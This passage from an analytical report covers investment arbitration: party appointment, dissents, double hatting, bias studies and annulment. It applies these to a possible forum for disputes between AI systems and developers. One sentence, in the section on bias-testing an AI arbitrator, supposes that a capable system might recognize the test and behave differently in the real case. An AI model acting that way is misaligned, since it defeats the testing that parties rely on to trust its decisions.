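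Brower and Rosenberg, in *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale*, defended party appointment. They pointed out that states have named their own arbitrators since the Jay Treaty of 1794, and that a loser is more likely to accept an award from a tribunal it helped create. They thought that a vetted list would favor candidates with connections to the institution that keeps it. They also argued that no party would want an arbitrator with a reputation for bias, because such an arbitrator loses influence over the other two. That last argument is insufficient, because a party gains most from an arbitrator who favors it without showing it.

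Paulsson suspected that parties insist on the right to choose an arbitrator mainly because they distrust whoever would otherwise choose. If so, the right matters most to a party with no influence over the appointing institution, and an AI party is likely to have none.

### Thirty-four dissents

*Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent* (2015) recounts van den Berg's survey of about 150 published decisions in investment cases. In 34 of them, or 22 percent, a party-appointed arbitrator wrote a separate opinion. In all 34, the side that had appointed the opinion's author lost in whole or in part. If the two sides' appointees had been equally likely to dissent, the odds against this would have been about 17 billion to one. In commercial arbitration, the dissent rate was only around 8 percent. Van den Berg feared that dissent had become an obligation for the loser's appointee, and called for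 party-appointed arbitrators to stop dissenting until the arbitration community had dealt with the problem.

Brower and Rosenberg replied that 78 percent of the decisions had no dissent, and that the dissent rate fell to 12 percent in 2010. The US Supreme Court's rate was 62 percent. They attributed the dissents to the arbitrators' "shared outlook" with the party that appointed them, and argued that this showed only that the party's lawyers had chosen carefully. Van den Berg answered that litigants do not appoint Supreme Court judges, and doubted that a shared outlook could explain why 100 percent of the dissents favored the party that had appointed the dissenter.

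The parties' choice of sympathetic arbitrators could explain most dissents by the losing side's appointee. If each side picks a sympathizer, the loser's pick will nearly always be the one who disagrees with the result. But this is a weak defense of party appointment, because it implies that the two appointees' votes roughly cancel out and the presiding arbitrator decides the case.

The pattern is less extreme in newer data. Peinhardt and Miller studied cases completed by 2022 and found dissents in 14 percent of them. An investor-appointed arbitrator's first dissent favored the investor 70 percent of the time, and a state-appointed arbitrator's first dissent favored the state 76 percent of the time. These figures may differ from van den Berg's because the studies covered different cases or classified opinions differently.

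They also followed 472 arbitrators through their later work as arbitrators, lawyers and experts.

| Role in a later case | Change in probability after a first dissent, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Arbitrator appointed by the investor | +11 |
| Arbitrator appointed by the state | +28 |
| Presiding arbitrator | −17 |
| Lawyer for the investor | −10 |
| Lawyer for the state | −8 |
| Expert | −4 |

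A first dissent in favor of an investor was associated with a 19-point rise in the probability that an investor would appoint the arbitrator, and one in favor of a state with a 27-point rise in the probability that a state would. Peinhardt and Miller conclude that dissents signal partisan sympathy and somewhat hurt an arbitrator's other career prospects.

The results are correlations. The model estimates which role a person had in each later case, given that they had one, so the changes in the table add up to zero. Dissenters' later work included a larger share of party appointments and a smaller share of presidencies, but they did not necessarily get more work overall.

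### Testing for affiliation

Parties may select arbitrators who already agree with them, or arbitrators may come to favor whoever appointed them. It is hard to tell from past cases which is happening, because parties do not appoint at random, so Puig and Strezhnev (2017) ran an experiment in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*. They gave arbitration professionals a short hypothetical dispute and asked how the parties should divide the costs. They told some participants, chosen at random, that one party had appointed them, and gave the others a blind appointment, in which the arbitrator does not know who made it.

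*Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2016) reports an experiment with 266 participants in which being appointed by a party made people about 20 percentage points more likely to shift costs onto the other side. Appointments were assigned at random, so the effect did not come from parties choosing people who already favored them. The effect on a real award could be smaller, because arbitrators have unusually wide discretion over costs and, on a real tribunal, have to persuade two colleagues.

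Blind appointment would address this bias, but the parties could still select sympathizers. The blinding might also be hard to maintain, because an arbitrator with known views could probably guess which side had appointed them as soon as the lawyers began to argue.

### Repeat appointments and double hatting

Puig (2014), in *Social Capital in the Arbitration Market*, mapped every ICSID appointment from 1972 to February 2014. He found a core of about 25 "power brokers". Men made up 93 percent of all the arbitrators. Two women, Brigitte Stern and Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler, held three-quarters of the appointments that went to women.

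Langford and colleagues thought Puig had undercounted the influence of lawyers and expert witnesses. They built a network of 3,910 people from 1,039 cases inside and outside ICSID, and gave presiding arbitrators extra weight. People who also worked as counsel then moved up the rankings. One of them, Stanimir Alexandrov, had 32 cases as an arbitrator and 31 as a lawyer by January 2017. In Langford's *The Changing Sociology of the Investment Arbitration Market*, newcomers make up only 5 percent of arbitrators each year. Parties in a billion-dollar case have good reason to want experience, so a small group is not necessarily biased. But its members will often meet again on other tribunals, which makes it awkward for them to rule on each other's conduct.

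Double hatting means working as an arbitrator in one case and as counsel in another at the same time. Langford, Behn and Lie, in *The Ethics and Empirics of Double Hatting* (2017), found that at least one arbitrator was doing this in 509 of 1,077 cases, or 47 percent. Such an arbitrator could write an award that helps a client in another case. By 2017, more than 600 people had served as arbitrators, and the most frequent double hatters were mostly established figures. These facts weaken defenders' arguments that the pool of qualified people is small and that lawyers need time to move into full-time arbitration.

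Telekom Malaysia appointed the French arbitrator Emmanuel Gaillard in its case against Ghana. He was also counsel for a different investor, which was trying to annul an award in favor of Morocco, and Ghana was relying on that award. A court in The Hague, the seat of the arbitration, told Gaillard to choose between the two roles, and he resigned as counsel.

### Challenging an arbitrator

Under the ICSID Convention, a party that wants to remove an arbitrator must show a "manifest" lack of the required qualities, including the capacity for independent judgment. The other two arbitrators decide the challenge. If they disagree, or if the party challenges a majority of the tribunal, the World Bank's president decides.

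In *Blue Bank v. Venezuela* (2013), the president at the time read "manifest" as meaning obvious and held that an appearance of bias was enough to disqualify an arbitrator. He removed one whose law firm was representing another investor against Venezuela. A month later, in *Burlington v. Ecuador*, he removed Francisco Orrego Vicuña. Ecuador had complained too late that the investor's law firm kept appointing him, but the challenge succeeded because he had questioned the ethics of Ecuador's lawyers while defending himself.

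Well under a tenth of the challenges decided at ICSID have led to the arbitrator's removal, though some arbitrators resign before a decision. The UNCITRAL rules set a lower standard, "justifiable doubts" about an arbitrator's impartiality or independence, and let the appointing authority decide instead of the arbitrator's colleagues.

Double hatting became a diplomatic issue in April 2018, when Austria's delegate cited the figures from Langford and colleagues in reform talks at UNCITRAL. UNCITRAL's 2023 Code of Conduct for arbitrators restricts the practice. Unless the parties agree otherwise, an arbitrator may not act at the same time as counsel or expert in another investment case that involves the same government measures, the same or related parties, or the same provisions of the same treaty. After the case ends, the restriction continues for three years for the same measures or parties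 and for one year for the same treaty provisions. Candidates must also disclose their investment cases from the past five years.

The code binds arbitrators only if the treaty or the parties adopt it, and it does not change ICSID's "manifest" standard. Its ban on double hatting would probably not have applied to Gaillard, because the Ghana and Morocco cases involved different measures, parties and treaties. Ghana would still have needed to argue that he was not impartial.

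### Neutrality without a third country

ICSID normally requires most of a tribunal's members to come from countries other than the host state and the investor's home state. For example, a Swede can decide a dispute between a Canadian company and Mali. But a dispute between a developer and an AI system has no such third group to draw from, because any arbitrator must be either a human or an AI system.

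In an ordinary contract case this may not matter much. If a developer fails to deliver promised computing time, the developer pays the award and a retired judge in Nairobi loses nothing. It matters more when a case would settle something for humans in general, such as whether governments owe compensation for shutting down AI systems, because every human arbitrator would then have a small stake in the result.

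The arrangement closest to present law is a tribunal of three humans, one of them appointed by the AI party's proxy. Puig and Strezhnev's experiment suggests that this arbitrator would lean somewhat toward the proxy, offsetting the bias of the developer's appointee. But arbitrators hoping for future work might favor the developer, which could have hundreds of contracts with AI systems, while a proxy created for one system might appear only once. Investors avoid this problem because their law firms appear in many cases. Proxies could do the same by sharing lawyers or by having one foundation bring claims for many systems.

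Choosing the presiding arbitrator would remain a problem. An AI party has no reason to trust a list like ICSID's, to which only states and the World Bank's president can add names. Dar and Praštalo (2023), in *The Investor–State Arbitration Legitimacy Crisis*, warn that permanent panels may just shift the lobbying to the selection of their members. For a better list, proxies would nominate half the candidates and developers the other half. Each side would then strike and rank candidates, as parties do at the Dutch institute.

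A mixed panel would put humans and AI systems on the same tribunal. Similarly, from the fourteenth century until 1870, a foreigner in an English court could ask for a jury made up half of foreigners. Because the verdict had to be unanimous, neither half could outvote the other. An arbitral tribunal decides by majority, so if a human and an AI arbitrator disagreed, the decision would fall to the presiding arbitrator, who would also be either a human or an AI. Requiring unanimity would let the developer's appointee block any award, which would suit a developer that already has the finished work.

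An AI system could also decide alone. *Don't rage against the machine* proposes AI as the cure for party appointments, on the ground that self-interest affects the choice of arbitrator whether parties or institutions make it. But whoever builds or runs an AI arbitrator may also have an interest in the outcome. If it were a copy of the AI party, it would be judging its own case, and if the respondent had built it, the AI party would have no reason to accept it. A system from a rival developer would be better, though the rival might gain from an award against its competitor.

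The parties could test an AI arbitrator for bias by giving it the same case a thousand times, changing only which side was human or who had made the appointment, and checking whether the result changed. Nobody can run this test on a person, so Puig and Strezhnev had to compare different people in two groups. The AI test would cover only the exact version of the system tested, so both sides would need proof that nobody had altered it before the hearing. A very capable system might also recognize the test and behave differently in the real case.

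### AI arbitrators and enforceable awards

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) already offers an AI arbitrator, but a human revises and issues its awards. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the system was open only to low-value construction disputes that needed no witnesses, and both sides had to agree to use it. The AAA had trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. The system summarizes the claims, lets the parties comment on the summary, analyzes the evidence and drafts an award for the human arbitrator.

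The AAA projected that cases that normally take 60 to 75 days would take 30 to 45, a larger saving than the 20 to 25 percent reported from trials. It planned to add other industries and higher-value claims during 2026. In March it released a simulator, based on the same system, that gives one party a non-binding prediction of the outcome. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Neutral in the Machine?* points out that a party can challenge and replace a human neutral but has no equivalent procedure for the simulator's output.

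The human signature matters because courts may not treat a decision made only by a machine as an award. The New York Convention refers to awards "made by arbitrators", and Akin Gump warns that a losing party could argue that an AI-drafted award does not qualify or that enforcing it would violate public policy. Dutch law expressly requires an arbitrator to be a natural person. The ICSID Convention requires "persons of high moral character", so it would probably have to be amended before an AI could sit on an ICSID tribunal.

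Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, argues that American courts cannot enforce an award made by AI alone under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. "Arbitrator" meant a human at the time, and the act lets courts cancel awards for corruption or partiality, which Evans thinks only a human can show. Imre Szalai, a law professor, argues that the act should cover an AI arbitrator the parties knowingly chose, because the merchants who lobbied for the act wanted quick decisions by whatever method the parties preferred. Evans replies that an agreement to obey an AI system, or a coin toss, is only a contract. The winner would have to sue on it in an ordinary court, which an AI party would have chosen arbitration to avoid.

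Letters Blogatory's *Yellow alert for arbitration*, a response to a company selling a fully automated arbitrator called Arbitrus.ai, objects more broadly that law is made by humans for humans, so only humans can have rights. It also questions whether anything else can be a judge or an arbitrator. But companies, which are not human, have held legal rights for centuries. If the argument were right, it would also rule out an AI claimant, whoever sat on the tribunal.

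| Tribunal | Who has the deciding vote | Would courts enforce its award today? |
|---|---|---|
| Three humans, one appointed by the proxy | A human chosen jointly or by an institution | Yes, if the proxy is the claimant |
| Humans and AI systems together | The presiding arbitrator, human or AI | Doubtful |
| An AI system alone | The system, or anyone able to alter it | Probably not in the United States |
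| An AI draft with a human signature | The human who signs | Probably |

A forum that wants enforceable awards now should therefore have human arbitrators sign them. An AI system that both sides have tested could still draft the decision, and the forum could require the arbitrators to publish that draft with their reasons for any change.

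## Testing whether tribunals favor investors or states

Critics say investment tribunals favor investors, and defenders reply that investors lose about half their cases. A win rate cannot settle the argument, because it depends on which disputes reach a tribunal as well as on how the tribunal decides them. Researchers have therefore looked for bias in other ways, with mixed results.

### Who wins at ICSID

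In calendar 2025, tribunals upheld the investor's claims at least in part in 53 percent of the cases they decided, according to ICSID. The long-run figure is 49 percent. HSF Kramer compares fiscal years, which run from July to June, and reports a fall from 57 percent in fiscal 2025 to 37 percent in fiscal 2026. Calendar 2025 covers the second half of fiscal 2025 and the first half of fiscal 2026, so its figure includes some of the same cases as each of the fiscal-year figures.

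| | 1972–2025 | July 2024–June 2025 | Calendar 2025 | July 2025–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims upheld at least in part (share of decided cases) | 49% | 57% | 53% | 37% |
| All claims rejected on the merits (share of decided cases) | 29% | 24% | 31% | 40% |
| No damages awarded (share of decided cases) | 54% | 51% | 60% | 70% |
| Settled or discontinued (share of concluded cases) | 34% | 21% | 33% | 37% |

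The fall could be due to luck, because tribunals decide few cases each year. ICSID's damages figures imply that they decided about 35 in calendar 2025 and about 37 in fiscal 2026. If investors had an even chance in every case, luck alone would put their win rate between about 34 and 66 percent in 19 years out of 20. All three recent figures fall inside that range.

An investor can also win and receive nothing. In about 13 percent of the cases decided in 2025, the tribunal upheld a claim but awarded no damages. When tribunals do award damages, they usually award much less than the investor asked for, as figures from ICSID show:

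| Share of the claimed sum awarded | Awards in 2025 | All awards of damages since 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0 | 21% |
| 10–25% | 3 | 19% |
| 26–50% | 5 | 26% |
| 51–75% | 2 | 13% |
| 76–100% | 4 | 21% |

About two-thirds of the investors who won damages therefore got half of their claim or less. These figures leave out legal costs and interest, and Enyo Law's *What ICSID 2025 statistics mean for investors and states* (2026) points out that interest has become a major part of many awards. The figures are also poor evidence that tribunals award too little because, as Schultz and Dupont (2014) observe in *Investment Arbitration*, an investor that expects the tribunal to apply a discount can ask for more.

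### Why a win rate near half proves little

Suppose 100 investors each have a dispute with a state. With a neutral tribunal, their chances of winning would be spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and both sides can estimate them. An investor with less than a 30 percent chance does not file, because the case would cost too much. A state with more than a 70 percent chance of losing settles. The tribunal decides the remaining 40 cases, and investors win half of them.

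Now suppose the tribunal favors investors, which raises each investor's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and everyone knows it. Investors who would have a 10 percent chance before a neutral tribunal now have a 30 percent chance, so they file. States facing claims that would succeed 50 percent of the time before a neutral tribunal now expect to lose 70 percent of the time, so they settle.

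| | Neutral tribunal | Tribunal that favors investors |
|---|---|---|
| Never filed | 30 | 10 |
| Settled, state pays | 30 | 50 |
| Decided | 40 | 40 |
| Investor wins among decided cases | 20 (50%) | 20 (50%) |
| Investors who receive money | 50 | 70 |

The bias gets 20 more investors paid, but all 20 receive settlements, so the win rate stays at 50 percent. A researcher could detect the bias by measuring the strength of the decided cases, because investors deserved to win only 30 percent of those that reached the biased tribunal. The bias would also show up briefly in the win rate if it took the parties by surprise. Investors would win 70 percent of the cases already under way, until both sides changed which cases they filed and settled.

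George Priest and Benjamin Klein described this kind of selection in 1984. Because of it, *Who Wins in International Investment Arbitration Disputes?* objects to studies that count only decided cases.

A win rate far from half does not prove bias either. *What Explains the Low Success Rate of Investor-State Disputes?* (Pelc, 2017) reports that governments have spent an average of about $5.5 million defending an ICSID case. An investor with similar costs and $100 million at stake would break even with a 5.5 percent chance of winning, if a win recovered the full sum. If the investors in the example filed every claim with at least a 10 percent chance of winning, they would win 40 percent of their cases before the neutral tribunal.

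Real settlements are hard to interpret because the terms are usually secret. Pelc could find the sum paid in only 31 of them. Of the ICSID cases that ended without a decision, half ended at both parties' request, which usually suggests a settlement. Another 24 percent ended at one party's request, and 10 percent ended because nobody had paid the required advances. Some investors in these cases may have accepted a good offer, while others may have run out of money.

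Rao (2019), in *Empirical Essays on the Institutional Design of Investor-State Dispute Settlement*, found that states become less likely to settle as an election approaches, probably because leaders fear looking weak. Some strong claims that would otherwise have settled may therefore go to a decision, which would raise investors' win rate without any change in the tribunals.

### Rich and poor states

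Researchers can partly avoid the problem by comparing groups of cases. If tribunals treat poor states unfairly, those states should lose more often than rich states facing equally strong claims. Franck tested this in *Development and Outcomes of Investment Treaty Arbitration* (2009), using the awards that were public by June 2006. Only 47 of them had a clear winner on a treaty claim and a presiding arbitrator of known nationality. Franck found no significant link between the result and the wealth of either the respondent state or the presiding arbitrator's home country, and no reliable link between that wealth and the amount of damages.

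The sample could not support Franck's conclusion that the system as a whole "functions fairly". In Rao's reanalysis, investors were 5 percentage points less likely to win against OECD members, with a standard error of 12 points. The data were therefore compatible with anything from a 29-point advantage for OECD members to a 19-point disadvantage.

Schultz and Dupont collected 541 claims filed between 1972 and 2010 under treaties, contracts and domestic laws. States had won 102, investors had won 87, and the parties had settled 109. Most of the others were still pending. In 88 percent of the claims, the investor came from a high-income country. In almost every year from 1997, investors from developed countries filed more claims against other developed countries than against developing ones. They take this as evidence that arbitration was no longer mainly a tool of rich countries against poor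 ones. But they count upper-middle-income countries, such as Argentina at the time, as developed. They also found that high-income states won more of their decided cases than low-income states did.

Rao then assembled a larger set of 739 treaty cases, of which tribunals had decided 309. The table compares how often states won in the three data sets.

| Data | Decided cases | Richer states won | Poorer states won |
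|---|---|---|---|
| Franck | 47 | 61% (OECD) | 59% (non-OECD) |
| Schultz and Dupont | 189 | 69% (high-income) | 50% (low-income) |
| Rao | 309 | 73% (OECD) | 54% (non-OECD) |

The gap in the larger samples is 19 points, well within the range consistent with Franck's data. Pelc also found that richer states won more often. The studies' results therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest, and poor states do seem to lose more often.

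It is much harder to say why. Poor states may have signed treaties that promised investors more. Rao tested this by scoring each treaty on how many of seven common obligations it contained and how heavily it qualified them. The treaties in cases against OECD members were slightly more generous to investors, yet those states won more often. With controls for the treaty's terms and the state's political system, OECD members were still about 18 percentage points less likely to lose than other states.

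Poor states may also break their promises more often, because weak courts and ministries make violations more likely. An investor who wins against such a state may simply have had a good case. Daniel Behn, Tarald Berge and Malcolm Langford raise this question in the title of *Poor States or Poor Governance?* (2017). *International Arbitration of Investment Disputes* tries to separate the two explanations and finds that higher income and an unusually strong rule of law each reduce the probability that an investor wins. Poor governance therefore does not account for the whole gap. Pelc measured democracy instead of the rule of law and found that, among states of similar wealth, more democratic ones did slightly worse.

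Better lawyers could explain some of what remains. Franck and Wylie (2015), in *Predicting Outcomes in Investment Treaty Arbitration*, found that investors with experienced lawyers were more likely to win damages. When the state had experienced lawyers, investors tended to win a smaller share of what they had claimed. Even an impartial tribunal can favor the side with better lawyers, which puts states that cannot afford them at a disadvantage.

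Rich states might also be better at settling strong claims, leaving tribunals with weak ones. Rao adjusted for this with a two-step model, which first estimates the probability that a case reaches a decision and then corrects the estimated result. The method needs a factor that affects settlement but not the ruling. Like Pelc, Rao used whether the amount claimed was public, on the theory that compromise is harder when everyone knows the figure. The gap between rich and poor states remained after the adjustment.

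This correction is doubtful. Awards often state the amount claimed, so in some cases the sum may be public only because the parties did not settle. The factor would then be partly a result of reaching a decision, but the method requires it to be a cause.

None of these comparisons directly measures how strong the claims were, so the evidence is not enough to support Rao's conclusion that tribunals may be biased against developing states. Schultz and Dupont acknowledge this limitation in their own data. They describe a partial remedy from *Are Arbitrators Political?* (2012), in which Michael Waibel and Yanhui Wu studied whether arbitrators' politics affect their decisions. Waibel and Wu asked five practitioners with direct knowledge of selected cases to judge how straightforward the legal issues were. These judgments control for the strength of claims better than a country's democracy score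 does, but they do not cover disputed facts, and practitioners who know a case may also know who won it, which could influence their judgments.

### How tribunals read ambiguous treaties

*Arbitrator Behaviour in Asymmetrical Adjudication* (Van Harten, 2012) examined how tribunals resolved disputed points of law about their own jurisdiction, rather than who won. For example, many treaties do not specify whether a minority shareholder can claim for harm to the company. Van Harten called a ruling "expansive" if it allowed more claims and "restrictive" if it allowed fewer. He reviewed the public awards in 140 cases, and his statistical tests used 515 rulings from 100 of them.

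Arbitrators took the expansive view 76 percent of the time. They did so in 92 percent of the rulings on minority shareholders, but in only half of those on whether an investor could borrow better terms from the host state's other treaties. In related work, Van Harten found that tribunals let claims proceed in 14 of 19 cases where the investor had not observed the treaty's waiting period, and in 15 of 17 where the investor appeared not to have complied with a clause requiring it to choose between local courts and arbitration.

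Van Harten suspected that arbitrators' incentives were responsible. Only investors can start these cases, so arbitrators as a group get more work if investors find the system attractive. His method has an advantage because a treaty's meaning depends less on the facts of each case than the outcome does. He described the evidence as tentative and accepted that some possible explanations involved no improper bias.

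The comparison with 50 percent is the weak point, because a neutral tribunal would split evenly only if the two readings were equally good in law, and they may not be. States can also raise weak objections at little extra cost. A state that raises five bad objections and rightly loses them all adds five expansive rulings to the data.

Van Harten also reported that arbitrators were especially expansive when the investor came from Britain, France or the United States. A comparison between investors does not depend on the 50 percent benchmark, so this result would have been stronger evidence of bias. But Rao could not reproduce it with a nearly identical data set. None of the three groups differed significantly from investors from other countries, and German investors did significantly worse. Rao suspects that the original tests did not compare the groups with one another. In *Arbitrator Behaviour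 in Asymmetrical Adjudication (Part Two)*, Van Harten extended the approach to 14 legal issues. He again found the patterns he expected and gave similar warnings about other explanations.

### Votes and reappointment

If arbitrators favor whoever can give them work, their votes should show it. Rao tested whether ICSID arbitrators vote to build a reputation that would attract future appointments, and whether they favor the parties responsible for more of their past appointments. Rao found no evidence of either. Over time, arbitrators' records moved toward the ICSID average instead of becoming more favorable to one side.

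This result conflicts with Van Harten's explanation, but not necessarily with Puig and Strezhnev's experiment on party appointments. An arbitrator could favor the side that appointed them in the current case without being influenced by earlier appointments. Rao's test would also miss a bias that all arbitrators shared from the start of their careers, because it looks for changes and differences among them.

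Julian Donaubauer, Eric Neumayer and Peter Nunnenkamp (2017) studied how arbitrators' bias and experience affect who wins. Parties choose their own arbitrators, so the strength of the claims may partly explain any link such a study finds between an arbitrator and a result.

### Why investors file claims they usually lose

Pelc studied 742 treaty disputes filed from 1993 onward and asked why investors keep bringing expensive cases that they mostly lose. More than 70 percent of the disputes included a claim of indirect expropriation, in which the investor keeps its property but the state allegedly destroys much of its value, often through regulation. Only 16 percent alleged that the state had taken the property outright. Investors won 21 percent of the indirect expropriation disputes in the last decade of the data. They won fewer than 10 percent of such claims against democracies.

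Pelc argues that a losing claim can still benefit an investor if it deters governments from regulating. Suppose a tobacco company would win $50 million and expects to spend $5 million on the case, so it needs a 10 percent chance of winning to break even. If the case also delays a similar law in another country, saving the company $3 million, a 4 percent chance is enough. The company will then file weaker claims and lose more of them, even if the tribunals are neutral.

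The settlement figures fit this account. Investors settled 31 percent of direct expropriation claims but only 12 percent of indirect ones, as one would expect if some investors wanted a long, visible dispute. Pelc argues that indirect claims don't fail more often just because they are harder to prove, since investors would know this and bring fewer of them. Uncertainty about the law could also produce more weak cases, but the success rate kept falling even as tribunals issued more rulings, which should have reduced that uncertainty.

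Part of that fall may come from timing. Pelc dates cases by when the investor filed them, and 257 were still pending. Schultz and Dupont explain that a state can win quickly by defeating jurisdiction, while an investor has to go through the whole case to win. The decided cases among recent filings therefore include too many state victories. *Judicial Economy and Moving Bars in International Investment Arbitration* (Johns, Thrall and Wellhausen, 2019) argues that the worry about weak claims also overlooks judicial economy, the practice of deciding only as many legal points as a case requires. A tribunal that has already found unfair treatment may never rule on expropriation, and a count of successful claims can make the undecided claim look like a failure. This problem affects Pelc's main test less because that test uses the result of the whole case.

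Pelc does not observe investors' motives, so the deterrence theory remains an inference from who settles and who loses. Even so, it seriously weakens defenders' argument that investors' losses prove the system harmless, because some of the losing claims may have achieved their purpose before the tribunal ruled.

### What a human–AI forum would have to publish

A new forum could collect much of the evidence that these researchers lacked, but it would have to start collecting it with its first case, because developers may later refuse to disclose old settlements and some of the AI parties may no longer exist.

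| Data to publish | What researchers could test with it |
|---|---|
| Every registered promise, its due date and whether the developer kept it | Whether AI parties fail to file good claims |
| Settlements and withdrawals, with the sums and reasons | Whether AI parties accept worse terms |
| Independent ratings of each claim, made before the award | Whether decisions follow the strength of the claims |
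| Each arbitrator's vote on each issue, and who appointed the arbitrator | Whether arbitrators favor the side that appointed them |
| Sums claimed and awarded, and who paid the costs | Whether winning AI parties receive less |
| Each side's lawyers, funders and earlier cases | Whether experience explains the results |

ICSID already publishes some of this in summary form. For example, parties now have to disclose outside funding, and 12 percent of the cases registered in fiscal 2026 involved it. A human–AI forum would need to publish the data case by case rather than as yearly totals, because researchers have to compare similar claims.

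For the ratings, the forum could remove any sign of which side was the AI party from the written arguments and give them to several outside reviewers. The reviewers would estimate the claim's chance of success before the tribunal ruled, so the result could not influence them. If AI parties then won 35 percent of the claims that reviewers had rated at 50 percent, and companies won 50 percent of similarly rated claims, the forum would have to explain the gap. At least some of the reviewers should be AI systems, because human reviewers might share the arbitrators' bias.

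It would also help to draw presiding arbitrators by lot from a list both sides had approved, because differences between their records would then reflect the arbitrators rather than their cases. This would not reveal a bias they all shared, which is the greater worry if they are all human.

Researchers would need years of decisions from a small forum to test it for bias. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an 18-point gap in outcomes between claims by AI parties and similar claims by companies, they would need roughly 240 decided cases. Rao found a gap of that size between rich and poor states. ICSID takes more than six years to produce that many cases, and a new forum might take decades.

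A faster approach would be an experiment in which the forum asks 240 outside arbitrators to decide copies of a few real disputes, telling half of them that the claimant represents an AI system and the other half that it represents a company. A dispute over undelivered computing time, for example, reads much the same with either claimant. Any difference between the two groups beyond chance would come from the label. The experiment could miss some bias, because participants might be more careful about appearing fair than they would be in a private hearing. It also would not capture how arbitrators are influenced by hoping for more work from a large developer.

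If Pelc is right that publicity makes compromise harder, then if settlements were published immediately, more disputes would go to a decision instead of settling. The forum could withhold the terms for two years, or let accredited researchers see them sooner under a duty of confidentiality.

The register of promises matters most, because investment disputes have no equivalent. Pelc would ideally have compared the claims investors filed with all the breaches they could have challenged, but nobody has a list of those breaches. A developer could register each promise with the forum when making it and report by the due date whether it had kept it. The AI party's proxy should be able to check the entry, since a developer that controls the system's communications could otherwise hide a breach. If the register showed 60 broken promises and only three claims, the forum would need to find out what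 had happened to the other 57 before drawing any conclusion from its win rate.

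## Annulment and the New York Convention's grounds for refusing enforcement

A party that loses an arbitration has no right to a rehearing and can challenge the award only for a few serious defects. The procedure depends on whether the tribunal sat under the ICSID Convention.

| | ICSID award | Any other award |
|---|---|---|
| Who can cancel it | An ICSID committee | Courts at the seat |
| On what grounds | Five, in Article 52 of the ICSID Convention | Those in the seat's law, usually close to the New York Convention's |
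| Can courts elsewhere refuse to enforce it? | Not under the convention, though state immunity may protect the assets | Yes, on seven grounds in Article V of the New York Convention |
| After cancellation | Either side can take the dispute to a new tribunal | Most courts elsewhere refuse the award, but some enforce it |

### Annulment at ICSID

The loser normally has 120 days from the award to ask for annulment. The World Bank's president then appoints a committee of three people, none of whom sat on the tribunal. The committee can cancel all or part of the award but cannot rewrite it, so an investor cannot use annulment to get a larger sum.

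ICSID's *Updated Background Paper on Annulment* (2024) counts how often parties relied on each ground in the 125 annulment decisions up to the end of 2023. Most applicants relied on several grounds.

| Ground in Article 52 | Example | Decisions in which a party raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Improperly constituted tribunal | An arbitrator has the wrong nationality | 16 |
| Manifest excess of powers | The tribunal rules on a dispute the state never agreed to arbitrate | 121 |
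| Corruption of a tribunal member | An arbitrator takes money from one side | 0 |
| Serious departure from a fundamental rule of procedure | One side has no chance to answer the other's evidence | 99 |
| Failure to state reasons | A reader cannot follow how the tribunal reached its result | 115 |

The drafters deliberately kept the grounds narrow. A German expert feared that losing parties would use annulment to frustrate awards, and proposed that an excess of powers should count only if it was "manifest". Government delegates later voted 23 to 11 to keep that word, and 17 to 8 against allowing annulment for a "manifestly incorrect application of the law". Aron Broches had told an earlier meeting that mistakes of law and fact were "an inherent risk" of any judicial or arbitral decision.

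Committees have found it hard to apply this distinction between exceeding powers and getting the law wrong. In the *CMS* case against Argentina, which arose from the country's financial crisis, the committee found in 2007 that the tribunal had made serious legal errors in rejecting Argentina's emergency defense. But it left the $133 million in damages standing because, it said, it was not a court of appeal. Another American investor, Sempra, had won $128 million over the same crisis, from a tribunal with the same presiding arbitrator and much the same reasoning. In 2010 a different committee annulled that award in full, holding that the tribunal had exceeded its powers by failing to apply the treaty's emergency clause at all. Argentina therefore owed damages to CMS but not to Sempra, mainly because the two committees classified similar errors differently.

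ICSID counts 12 proceedings in which manifest excess of powers led to full or partial annulment, including the partial annulment of Occidental's award against Ecuador. By the end of 2023, the complaint that a tribunal was improperly constituted had succeeded only once, when a committee annulled a €128 million award against Spain in 2020. Stanimir Alexandrov, the frequent double hatter whom the investor had appointed, had not disclosed his connections with the investor's damages expert, with whom he had worked as a lawyer in other cases.

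By the end of 2025, tribunals had made 523 awards under the ICSID Convention, and committees had annulled 26 of them, 17 in part and 9 in full, according to ICSID. The law firm Linklaters, in *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026), calls these figures a testament to the finality of ICSID awards. But the resulting rate of 5 percent includes every award that nobody challenged. Committees had rejected 119 applications, so an applicant that got as far as a decision won at least something 18 percent of the time. (Parties or committees discontinued another 48 proceedings.)

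The system looked much less final in the 1980s, when committees annulled three awards and tribunals made only nine. Since 2011, committees have annulled 14 awards, while tribunals have made 396.

An annulment application can delay payment even when it has no chance of success. LALIVE (2024), a Swiss law firm, reports that committees had granted just over half of the requests to suspend enforcement during annulment proceedings. They made half of those suspensions conditional on the debtor providing financial security or a written undertaking, and ended just under half of the conditional ones because the debtor had not complied.

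An applicant who fails to get an award annulled may also have to pay costs. In a decision that ICSID published in July 2026, a committee refused to annul part of a $110.7 million award against Peru, finding at most a slight lack of "procedural courtesy". Peru had to pay more than $1.9 million in fees and costs (Mealey's, *ICSID Committee Won't Annul $110.7M Award Against Peru In Electricity Row*, 2026). A month earlier, an investor who had failed to win damages from Serbia also lost his annulment application and had to pay Serbia's legal fees (Mealey's, *Canadian Dairy Investor Loses Bid To Annul Dismissal Of 87M Euro Claim*, 2026).

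### Setting aside at the seat

Outside ICSID, the law of the seat provides the grounds for setting an award aside. Many countries base that law on the UNCITRAL Model Law, a template statute for international arbitration. More than 70 countries and federal states had adopted it by 2011, according to a foreword in the International Council for Commercial Arbitration's handbook for judges (ICCA 2024). The Model Law's grounds for setting aside nearly match the New York Convention's grounds for refusal, and the loser has three months to apply. England allows only 28 days. It also permits an appeal on a point of English law unless the parties have excluded that right, as they do by choosing the rules of certain large arbitration institutions.

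Setting aside is the more powerful remedy, because a refusal to enforce in one country leaves the winner free to try others. But the loser can sometimes skip the courts at the seat and resist enforcement wherever the winner finds assets. Waiting can be risky, because courts sometimes bar an objection that a party failed to raise in time during the arbitration or at the seat, as Fries, Molina and colleagues note in *Grounds to Refuse Enforcement*.

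### What the New York Convention requires of courts

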